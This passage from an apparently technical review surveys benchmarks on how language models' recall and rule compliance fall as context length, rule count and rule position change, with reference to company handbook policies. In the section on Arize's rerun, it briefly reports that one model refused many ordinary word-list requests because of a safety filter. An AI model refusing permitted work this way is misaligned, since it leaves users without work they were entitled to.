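
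This is some of the best evidence that length affects newer models, because the added text was ordinary, visible and easy to ignore. An agent that checks less might approve the two $2,800 invoices without adding them up. But the size of the effect in handbook work is uncertain, because most of the loss was on medium and hard problems, and many handbook decisions are easier than olympiad mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points after the plays, while Gemini 3 Flash lost none.

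### Recall from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how well newer models recall facts from much longer documents. A program generated descriptions of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could know from training. The same facts appeared as plain text, prose, tables or markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received up to 512,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models up to 128,000.

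All five models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts up to 64,000 tokens, whatever the format. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku recalled 82% to 87% in three formats but only 38% in plain text. Sonnet 5 recalled 85% to 97% at 256,000 tokens. At 512,000, plain text was its best format, with 87% recalled, compared with 67% in markdown and prose. Gemini stayed at 90% or above throughout. A company therefore can't assume that a layout that suits one model will suit another.

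Each length had its own set of questions, so a score could change just because the new questions were easier. Eliav therefore also repeated 20 questions about the 2,000-token version at every greater length. This exposed at least one false result. Gemini's recall in markdown seemed to improve from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but its score on the repeated questions was near the maximum at both lengths.

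Each longer document begins with the text of the shorter ones, so the answers to the repeated questions are always in the first 2,000 tokens. They therefore show only how well models answer questions about facts near the beginning when more text follows. The results may differ for a rule on page 60.

Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements, for example that a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the document gave 412,000. The models rarely agreed, and across 5,760 questions about facts missing from the document, they never invented an answer. Instead, they declined to answer more often as the text grew.

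| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

At 64,000 tokens, Haiku answered almost every direct question about a fact correctly, but declined to judge 70% of the false statements about the same kind of fact. A model that can state a fact evidently does not always use it to check a claim, and checking claims against a text is much of what a policy requires.

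Chroma saw similar behaviour with chat histories. It asked each model 306 questions twice, once with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens) and once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, and extra reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they said the information was missing when it was there. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short inputs work better, but it published its test code so that others can repeat the tests.

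### When the work grows with the text

Agents fail at much shorter lengths than these recall scores suggest. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The request stayed the same while the information the agent had to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each score covers 75 trials.

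| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to context length, but the amount of work also grew. A longer version of the exam task has more courses and announcements, so the agent has more dates to collect and more chances to miss one. At 256,000 tokens, the information also exceeded the context windows of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek, and the test software cut off the oldest part.

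The individual failures look like broken policy rules. One agent changed the column names in a file after being explicitly told to keep them. Another read the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found none that qualified and stopped. Letting the agent write a program that called the tools and returned only the result raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% at 128,000 tokens. This shortens the context and also moves the repetitive work into code, so either change or both could explain the improvement.

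In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given each item alone. The success rate fell gradually up to about 100 items and then collapsed. At 2,000 items, every model scored below 20%.

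The researchers then padded each item with irrelevant sentences, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. For 100 items, the input grew from about 14,000 to 33,000 tokens, but success rates barely changed. Across all their tests, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. When the number of items was fixed, the correlation with length nearly disappeared.

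The number of items mattered more than the length, partly because misjudging a single item usually makes the total wrong, just as one broken rule fails a strict test. The padding was also unusually easy to ignore, since it repeated the same few sentences between markers that labelled it irrelevant. Chen and colleagues did not test extremely long inputs, and they accept that length might matter more there.

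### Does lost recall explain broken handbook rules?

Models recall individual facts almost perfectly up to about 64,000 tokens. All but six of the handbooks in HANDBOOK.md are well below that length, yet the best model in November still failed nearly half of its trials. This suggests that lost recall is not the main reason models break handbook rules.

A rough calculation partly supports this. If each of the 12.7 criteria in an average task depended on a different rule, and the agent recalled each rule with 98% probability, it would recall all of them in about 77% of trials. Forgetting would cause failure in the other 23%, which is about half the observed failure rate. The true share is probably lower, because many criteria only check that the agent changed nothing else. However, recall may also be worse than assumed, because the agent's context includes emails, spreadsheets and its own earlier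 reasoning, and so can be much longer than the handbook alone.

A more serious objection is that recalling one fact on request is easier than applying many rules. Eliav asked for the star in a named system, so the question included what to look for. An email about an invoice does not mention the approval rule. Chroma's results show that accuracy falls faster with length when the question and the passage have little in common. An agent could therefore miss a rule that it would recite perfectly if asked.

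Models also recall information less well during other work. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models looked up a value in a long list either immediately or after solving a mathematics problem. They did substantially worse after the problem at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and often copied the value wrongly even when given the correct entry to look up. An agent that needs the $5,000 threshold after thirty tool calls is in a similar position, so its recall may be worse than its answers to direct questions suggest.

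Reasoning can also fail at lengths where recall is still perfect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on several tasks at the same lengths. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Many handbooks are that long, and applying a rule often takes several steps.

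The simple argument therefore rules out only the explanation that models cannot retrieve a clearly identified rule from a handbook of this size. Length could still make them overlook a rule, misremember it during the task or reason less carefully about it. Running each HANDBOOK.md task in three versions would help separate these causes: with only the relevant clauses, with the full handbook, and with the full handbook plus a copy of the relevant clauses beside the request. If the copy restored the score to the first version's level, the agent's main problem would be finding or remembering the rules. If the score stayed low, the surrounding text would be interfering with how the agent applies them.

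## How compliance falls as the number of rules grows

A longer policy usually contains more rules as well as more text. A higher rule count, meaning more rules that a model has to satisfy together in one answer, can lower the strict pass rate in two ways. The model has more chances to break a rule, even if it handles each one as reliably as before. The rules may also interfere with each other, so that the model handles each one less reliably. Splitting a long list across several calls might reduce interference, but it would not reduce the number of chances to break a rule, because the model would still have to follow all of them.

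### Required words, from 10 to 5,000

The first large measurement was a test called IFScale. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, gave 20 models a list of 10 to 500 words and told them to write a business report containing every word on it. A program searched each report for exact matches, so "customers" did not count as "customer". When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

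Kutomanov summarises three patterns of decline that the researchers found. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of required words, then got worse quickly and became erratic (threshold decline). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily (linear decline), while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early (exponential decline). With long lists, most errors were words left out altogether, and models favoured words from early in the list, according to Distyl AI's page on the test.

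Newer models do far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun from May 2026, in which current models included all 500 words. Arize therefore had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits:

- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. Beyond that it often spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
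- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words at 5,000. It also refused many requests, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000.

Arize sells software for monitoring agents, and it made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek across all list lengths, so the exact limits are uncertain. But it also reran three of the original models and got results within 3 points of the published ones for short lists and about 10 points for 500 words, which makes the improvement credible. Even so, including 99% of 5,000 words leaves 50 missing, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can be trusted with 5,000 rules.

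Including a word is also an unusually easy rule to follow. The model has to write the word only once, anywhere in the report, and nothing it writes later can undo that. A rule such as "never promise a refund" has to hold in every sentence. Kutomanov makes a different objection, that IFScale is difficult mostly because the model has to write a coherent report. Without that requirement a model could just list the words, and the original researchers discarded answers that did so. A longer list therefore adds rules and also makes the report harder to write.

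### One to ten rules on the same task

Harada and colleagues tested fewer rules but more kinds of them. They ran each of 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions, so the task stayed the same as the number of rules grew. According to Kutomanov's summary, GPT-4o's per-rule compliance fell from 94% with one instruction to 85% with ten, while its strict pass rate fell from 94% to 21%.

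If compliance with each instruction had stayed at 94% and errors were independent, the strict pass rate would have been about 54%. The extra chances of error therefore explain 40 of the 73 percentage points lost, and lower compliance with each instruction explains the other 33.

Harada and colleagues also asked whether a developer could predict the strict pass rate without testing every combination of instructions. They fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success changes by the same amount with each added instruction:

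$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,n$$

Here *P* is the strict pass rate, *n* is the number of instructions, and *a* and *b* are estimated from test results. The formula predicted the pass rate from *n* alone with an error of about 10%, even for combinations it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to results for one to nine instructions, it predicted the pass rate for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 test answers were enough for the writing tasks.

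This is an easy way to estimate how a prompt will perform with one or two more similar rules. But the test only covered going from nine instructions to ten, so it doesn't show whether the formula holds at 100.

An average can also hide a rule that models almost never follow. In a second test, the researchers had models write short Python programs under up to six style rules, one of which limited lines to 79 characters. As Kutomanov points out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the line limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when all six applied. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99% and 20%.

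A likely cause is another of the six rules, which required the program to include the MIT License, a standard copyright notice. The notice usually has a 78-character line, which becomes too long when "# " is added to mark it as a Python comment. A model can follow both rules, but only if it notices the problem and breaks the line differently. The share of programs that worked correctly stayed fairly stable as the researchers added style rules, so the extra rules mostly reduced compliance with each other.

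### Up to 160 rules in one essay

Eliav also tested how well the five models from the previous section's recall tests follow 10 to 160 rules at once. The models had to write a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule.

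The table shows the strict pass rates, each based on 160 essays.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model wrote a fully compliant essay with 120 or 160 rules. With 80 rules, Gemini passed in three of 160 attempts and Qwen 27B in one, so Eliav's abstract is very nearly right that every model is at zero by that point.

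These rates also give a rough estimate of how reliably each model followed a single rule. If failures are independent, a strict pass rate of *S* with *n* rules implies a per-rule compliance rate of *S*<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Model | Implied per rule, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
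| Qwen 35B | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.3% |

Claude Sonnet 5's implied failure rate per rule rises more than fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.5%. Had it stayed at 0.6%, Sonnet would have passed about 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80, instead of 24% and zero. Adding rules therefore made Sonnet more likely to break each one, as well as giving it more chances to fail. Qwen 27B's implied reliability per rule hardly changes between 10 and 40 rules, so the extra chances of error could account for almost all of its decline.

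The five permanent rules are harder than the word rules, and they make up half of a 10-rule list but only an eighth of a 40-rule list. The average rule therefore gets easier as the list grows, which should have raised the implied reliability. Sonnet's reliability on any given rule probably falls more than the table shows, and Qwen 27B's may also fall even though its figures are flat.

Comparing compliance with the same rules as the total grows avoids this problem. Eliav checked the five permanent rules separately. With 10 rules in total, at least 94% of Sonnet's essays obeyed all five, since 94% obeyed every rule. By 80 rules, the strict pass rate for those five had dropped to about zero. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that adding rules disrupts compliance with existing ones.

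The models had not necessarily lost track of the five rules, however. An essay that has to include dozens of given words easily runs over its word limit, so the word rules may have made the length rule much harder to satisfy. Many policies contain rules that make each other harder to follow in this way. For instance, a support agent may have to mention four disclaimers in a reply of under 100 words.

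#### Format and placement

Eliav presented the rules in the same four formats as in the recall tests, and again none was reliably best. Per-rule compliance with markdown and plain text mostly differed by no more than about 2 points, and the better format changed from one rule count to the next. The main exception was Qwen 35B, which did better with plain text at five of the six rule counts, including by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

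Gemini showed a much larger effect. With 40 rules, its per-rule compliance was 18 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and with 80 rules it was 15 points lower in tables. In many of these cases, the visible answer contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules. Testing only markdown and plain text would not have revealed this problem.

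Compliance also depended on whether the rules were in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised per-rule compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. A company that switches models should therefore test the placement again.

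### Why seven rules can be harder than 5,000 words

GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 required words in Arize's test, but in a test by Vasileva (2026) it failed most prompts with only seven rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules for a short text. The rules were of 36 kinds, all checkable by a program. Many were demanding, such as making sentences get steadily longer or including a sentence that correctly states its own word count. GPT-5.5 performed best. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below a 50% strict pass rate at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

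On average across the models, per-rule compliance with *k* rules was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added rule cut the compliance rate for every rule by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted per-rule compliance for prompts with nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 points. The starting value of 72% is low because models often failed the hardest rules even when each was the only rule. The limit of seven rules is therefore weak evidence of how well models would follow seven ordinary business rules.

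Compliance fell much more for some rules than for others. Models almost always obeyed an exact paragraph count when it was the only rule, but only about 40% of the time across all prompts. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell from 98% to 90%. Compliance fell twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words. It fell most for rules that models often narrowly missed, such as by writing 48 words instead of the required 50. Vasileva concludes that the models understood these rules but could not keep track of them while writing. This fits the IFScale results well, since a model doesn't need to keep track of a required word once it has written it.

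Vasileva also tested whether pairs of rules interfere with each other. On a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the rules always fail together), the correlation between two rules' failures averaged only 0.067. The few strong correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, so a wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentences. Vasileva infers that a developer can't avoid the decline by choosing compatible rules, and has to get the model to follow each rule more reliably instead.

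That conclusion goes further than the data. The test uses 36 kinds of rules and rejects combinations containing pairs that cannot both be satisfied. It rejected 32% of random combinations at four rules and 98% at twelve. A company's policy isn't screened for such conflicts. Failures are also not close to independent in the pooled results. With eight rules, average per-rule compliance was 41%, which would give a strict pass rate of 0.08% if failures were independent, but the measured rate was 5.7%. A few strong models probably account for most of those successes.

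The scores of some models are doubtful for another reason. Vasileva asked the models to put their text between two markers and scored the whole response when the markers were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers only 47% of the time, so the scoring program may often have counted the model's preliminary notes as part of the text.

#### Conflicts between rules

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the decline to conflict between instructions. They built a test with up to ten instructions and scored how strongly the instructions pulled against each other. Conflict increased as they added instructions, and the score helped explain the drop in compliance. The Python example shows how even formally compatible rules can pull against each other.

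When two rules contradict each other, models tend to resolve the conflict consistently. Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy. All 15 models prioritized a ban on digits over a rule that the numbers in the text add up to a given total. They also prioritized including a required word over avoiding a forbidden letter. A policy with a hidden contradiction may therefore produce the same violation repeatedly, which makes the contradiction easier to spot in testing.

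#### Planning, checking and retrying

Planning before writing did not help in Vasileva's experiments. For GPT-5.5, it lowered the number of rules at which the strict pass rate dropped below 50% from eight to seven. Having the model check and revise its text raised the number from seven to eight. For Claude Opus 4.6, the number rose from three to five when the model wrote five versions and passed if any one satisfied all the rules. In practice, this method needs a reliable way to recognise the compliant version, and for many business rules no program can do that.

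Elder and colleagues measured a similar repair step, applied after the model has written its answer. It raised the share of instructions the model obeyed by up to 7 percentage points when there were two instructions and by up to 4 when there were ten. These gains are useful but much smaller than the losses that come with long lists.

### Instruction capacity

Kutomanov objects that almost all of these tests change both the number of rules and the difficulty of the task. When ten rules apply to the same essay, each new rule also restricts how the model can satisfy the others. To measure the effect of rule count alone, Kutomanov devised rules that cannot affect each other. The model receives a text of random nouns and a list of replacements such as "lake -> stone", and has to copy the text with every replacement made. Each occurrence of a listed word is a separate trial that the model either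 passes or fails.

In a paper from October 2026, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 such requests, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. This produced 642,430 trials. A statistical model then estimated the probability *π* that a given replacement is right:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \alpha + VS(v,s) + P(p) + M(m) + R(r) + b$$

The constant *α* is the value for the easiest possible request. The other terms adjust it for the text's length *v*, the word's position *s* in the answer, the share *p* of distinct words in the text that have a rule, the number of rules *m*, and the rule's place *r* in the list. The term *b* accounts for random differences in difficulty between requests.

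Each doubling of the number of rules raised the odds of an error by about half (a drop of 0.43 in the log-odds of success). The share of words in the text that the rules covered mattered more. With eight rules and a text made up only of the eight words they covered, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. When the text had 64 different words, it got practically all of them right with eight rules, even though the text was longer.

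From this model, Kutomanov calculates that the instruction capacity at 95% correct is about 37 to 38 rules for a short text in which few words have a rule. If every word has a rule, the capacity is 18 to 19 rules.

These figures are easy to misread, because they do not mean that 5% of replacements go wrong once there are 38 rules. Kutomanov adds up the costs of all the rules in the list and finds the length at which the total uses up the margin between an easy request and the 95% level:

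$$0.43\log_2 m \;+\; \sum_{r=2}^{m} 0.041\,\bigl(r^{0.74}-1\bigr) \;=\; 13.84$$

But the equation for a single replacement includes only the term for that replacement's own rule, not the sum over the list. With 38 rules and the same easy conditions, it gives an error rate of less than one in a million for a typical request. Kutomanov states that the capacity is a sum over the list, but the phrase "rules held at 95%" suggests otherwise. The capacity is better treated as an index for comparing models than as a limit on policy length.

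#### The comparison of seven models

A month later, Kutomanov (2026) found in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* that the original scoring had mixed up different kinds of error. If a model skipped a line while copying, the scoring counted every replacement it missed as a failure, even if the model could apply the rules correctly. At most 16% of the failures recorded in October were wrong replacements made at the right place in the text. Most of the rest happened because the model lost its place, which is a copying error rather than a failure to follow the rules.

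The November paper scores these errors separately and compares seven small or inexpensive models. It defines capacity at 50% correct instead of 95%, because the 95% figure depends on how much requests vary in difficulty, and that variation changes with the load.

| Model | Instruction capacity at 50% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 rules | 32.8–40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 | 29.8–39.4 |
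| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 | 20.9–26.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 15.3–23.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 | 15.8–18.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 | 13.4–15.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 | 8.0–12.6 |

GPT-4o mini's 36.4 looks like the October result of 37 to 38, but the comparable October figure, at 50%, was 44 to 46.

The ranking casts doubt on the index. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, comes first, ahead of much newer models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning comes last with a capacity of 10 rules, although Kutomanov reports that the number of rules hardly affected how well it followed them within the measured range. Its low capacity must therefore come from other terms in the index, such as a rule's place in the list. The separate measurements are more informative than the index. For example, replacements became less reliable in five of the seven models as the number of rules grew,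 and hardly changed in the other two.

### Rules that are in the policy but do not apply

In all of these experiments, every rule on the list is active, whereas only six of the 400 rules in the earlier handbook example applied to an invoice. The results show how compliance changes as the number of active rules grows from 6 to 40, but not how it changes when 394 inactive rules are added to the same six active ones.

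The closest evidence comes from tool use, since an agent with many tools needs only a few of them for any one request. Kutomanov's November paper cites LongFuncEval (Kate and colleagues, 2025), in which the quality of tool calls fell by 7% to 85%, depending on the model, as the number of available tools grew. Unused tools can evidently make tool calls worse. However, a longer list of tools also makes the text longer, and choosing the right tool differs from obeying a rule.

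Inactive rules could also cause a model to apply a rule where it does not belong, such as asking a manager to approve a $40 lunch that doesn't need approval. Kutomanov measured something similar by counting how often a model changed a word that had no rule into a word from the replacement list. GPT-4o mini did this to about 0.7% of such words in the October data, and all seven models did it more often as the share of words with rules increased. But each of Kutomanov's rules applied somewhere in the text, so this is not a direct test of inactive rules either.

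Whether inactive rules distract the model affects how a company should organise its policy. Qi and colleagues suggest splitting a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. That approach and Anthropic's tree of files keep inactive rules out of the context, which should improve compliance if those rules distract the model. If they are harmless, the company gains little beyond lower costs and risks the model never opening the right file.

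The number of active rules alone probably explains only a small part of the failures on company handbooks. If a model met each criterion 99.4% of the time, the reliability implied by Claude Sonnet 5's essays for lists of 10 rules, it would meet all the criteria of an average HANDBOOK.md task about 92% of the time. The best score in November was 52.3%. Criteria are not the same as rules, and the models differ, but the gap is large. Eliav's rules state exactly which word to include or how many paragraphs to write, while an agent often has to combine a handbook rule with a definition, an exception and a set of records to work out what to do.

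## Where a rule stands, and what attention explains

Moving the $5,000 expense rule from page 60 of a handbook to page 2 leaves the content of the rules unchanged, so if an agent then obeys the rule more often, the difference is a position effect. The relevant position may be the rule's place in the whole document, its place in a list of rules, or its distance from the request. Position effects matter in practice because rearranging a handbook is much easier than shortening it. They also show that the model was able to follow the rule in at least one place.

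### Facts and rules in the middle of a text

The best-known position effect comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. The models they tested answered questions from a set of documents and looked up values in long lists. According to Kutomanov, accuracy was highest when the needed item was at the very beginning or end of the input and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built for long inputs.

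*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar U-shaped curve in small open models recalling facts from a list. Every model recalled early facts better (a primacy effect), but only some recalled the last facts better (a recency effect). The recency effect also differed between two versions of the same model family, which suggests it depends on details of training.

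Any such curve must be shallower in newer models, at least for direct questions. The models in Eliav's tests recalled nearly every fact up to 64,000 tokens, so they cannot have missed many in the middle.

Standing rules might still behave differently from facts that a question asks for. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this by placing one rule at different positions in a 250-line file of project instructions for Claude Code. The rule told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent never wrote this comment. McMillan ran 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each position.

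| Line of the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

Compliance did not dip when the rule was in the middle. It was slightly higher when the rule was at the top, but the 5.9-point gap between top and bottom could be due to chance. The experiment rules out only effects larger than about 6 points. The coding task mattered far more than the rule's position. Across all the sessions with this model and project, compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar.

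This is the most realistic test of position with a recent model, but its 250-line file is short compared with a handbook. The agent's context also fills up with code and tool results, so moving the rule within the file hardly changes its distance from the function the agent is writing. The test therefore provides little evidence about the effect of putting a rule next to the request.

### Order within a list of rules

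*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the study behind IFScale, divided the error rate on required words in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio of 2 means that a model got late words wrong twice as often as early ones. The ratio was close to 1 with few words, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and moved back towards 1 beyond 300.

The ratios for small lists are unreliable because the models made so few mistakes on them. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning had a ratio of 3.33 at 100 words, based on about 26 errors in five reports, and 0.49 at 250 words. The ratios are more consistent for larger lists. They were above 1 for 21 of the 23 combinations of model and setting at 250 words, and for all of them at 500 words, where they ranged from 1.04 to 1.78.

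Order evidently still mattered when models had 500 words to include, although the researchers conclude that overwhelmed models fail uniformly and that putting important rules first then helps less. The ratio of late to early error rates has to approach 1 when a model gets nearly everything wrong. GPT-4o mini included only 10.4% of the 500 words and had a ratio of 1.07. If its error rate in the middle third was average, it included about 13% of the early words and 7% of the late ones, which is still a large relative difference. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 78% of the early words and 60% of the late ones.

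It is unknown whether a rule's position matters for current models. In Arize's rerun, these models included all 500 words, so there were no errors to compare. Arize did not report errors by position for longer lists.

Kutomanov's word-replacement test gives a cleaner measurement for one older model, GPT-4o mini, because the rules in the test can't affect each other. The formula for this model implies that the odds of an error are about 1.8 times as high for the 38th rule as for the first, and about 11 times as high for the 256th. Kutomanov later found that some of the errors behind this formula were copying slips.

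Other experiments found that the direction of the bias varies. In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a sentence containing 3 to 20 given words, and shuffled each set of words 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B included early words more often, while Llama 2 7B favoured late ones. The paper also lists Llama 3 8B among the models that favour late words, but its plot for that model shows inclusion falling from the first word to the last. The evidence for opposite biases therefore comes mainly from one small model, Llama 2 7B.

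*The SIFo Benchmark* (2024) reports a preliminary test of all 720 possible orders of six rules on 20 tasks. The effect of order depended on both the model and the kind of rule. In tests with up to ten instructions, Elder and colleagues found no consistent link between position and compliance, and models generally followed rules in the middle at least as well as the first or last. Eliav compared the system prompt with the user message, and the results were also inconsistent across models.

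### Putting the hardest rules first

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether difficult rules should come before easy ones. They gave 200 tasks with seven rules each to six models, most of them small, and ranked the kinds of rules by how often the models broke them. They then arranged each set of rules in 12 orders, ranging from easiest first to hardest first, for a total of 24,000 prompts.

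In a second version, the user gave the task first and then added the rules one at a time, and the model revised its answer after each. The table shows per-rule compliance for Llama 3 8B in both versions, with the kinds of rules ordered from hardest to easiest. It omits keyword and letter-case rules.

| Kind of rule | All at once, easiest first | All at once, hardest first | One at a time, easiest first | One at a time, hardest first |
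|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Opening or closing text | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Required elements, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
| All rules | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models follow rules best when the rules are ordered from hardest to easiest. When all the rules were given at once, however, most of the gain could be explained by models following early rules better. Compliance with the rules about language and commas improved greatly when they moved to the front, while compliance with the two easiest kinds fell slightly when they moved to the back. Hard rules have more to gain from an early position. The strict pass rate rose only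 from 2.0% to 3.5%.

When the rules came one at a time, putting the hardest first mostly helped with the easy rules, which then came last. Llama 3 8B seems to have often undone its earlier formatting when it revised the answer for a later rule. Hardest first was the better order in both versions, but apparently for opposite reasons, since recent rules had the advantage in this version and early rules had it in the other. The same order may not help with a different model or a longer policy.

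### Repeating the rules beside the request

In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested models on conversations about images, with up to six rules scattered through each, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. When the researchers repeated all the rules at the end of the input, models obeyed many that they had previously broken.

| Model | Compliance, rules scattered | Compliance, rules also at the end | Share of the shortfall removed |
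|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% | 89% |

Epstein and colleagues also generated four answers at each turn and counted how often all four obeyed every rule. This happened in 16% of cases with scattered rules and in 43% with the rules repeated.

They conclude that the main difficulty is retrieving the rules from the conversation. The results support this well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke almost no rules when they appeared at the end. Gemini 1.5 Pro still broke about a quarter of them, so something else caused half of its original shortfall.

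Even for Claude, the experiment does not show why the scattered rules failed. Repeating the rules moves them closer to the answer, but it also gives the model a second copy and gathers them into a single list. Adding the same list at the start of the conversation instead would show how much of the gain comes from closeness alone.

#### Mittal's reminder

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a larger recovery. Each test prompt asked for a piece of writing that followed one formatting rule, then added a second task, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. The second task lowered compliance by an average of 10.2 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 8.9 for o4-mini and 6.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. In one condition, DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance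 with bans on certain words did not fall.

A different prompt brought compliance to between 90% and 100% in every condition. It stated the rule once at the top, under a heading that marked it as important, and ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." Kutomanov describes this as repeating the instruction at the end, but the last line is a general reminder that does not restate the rule.

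The new prompt also left out the original writing task. A model that previously had to write an essay and answer a trivia question now only had to answer the question, and the average response in that case fell from 558 to 248 tokens. In most conditions compliance was higher than it had been before Mittal added a second task. The improvement therefore comes from the heading, the reminder and the lighter workload together.

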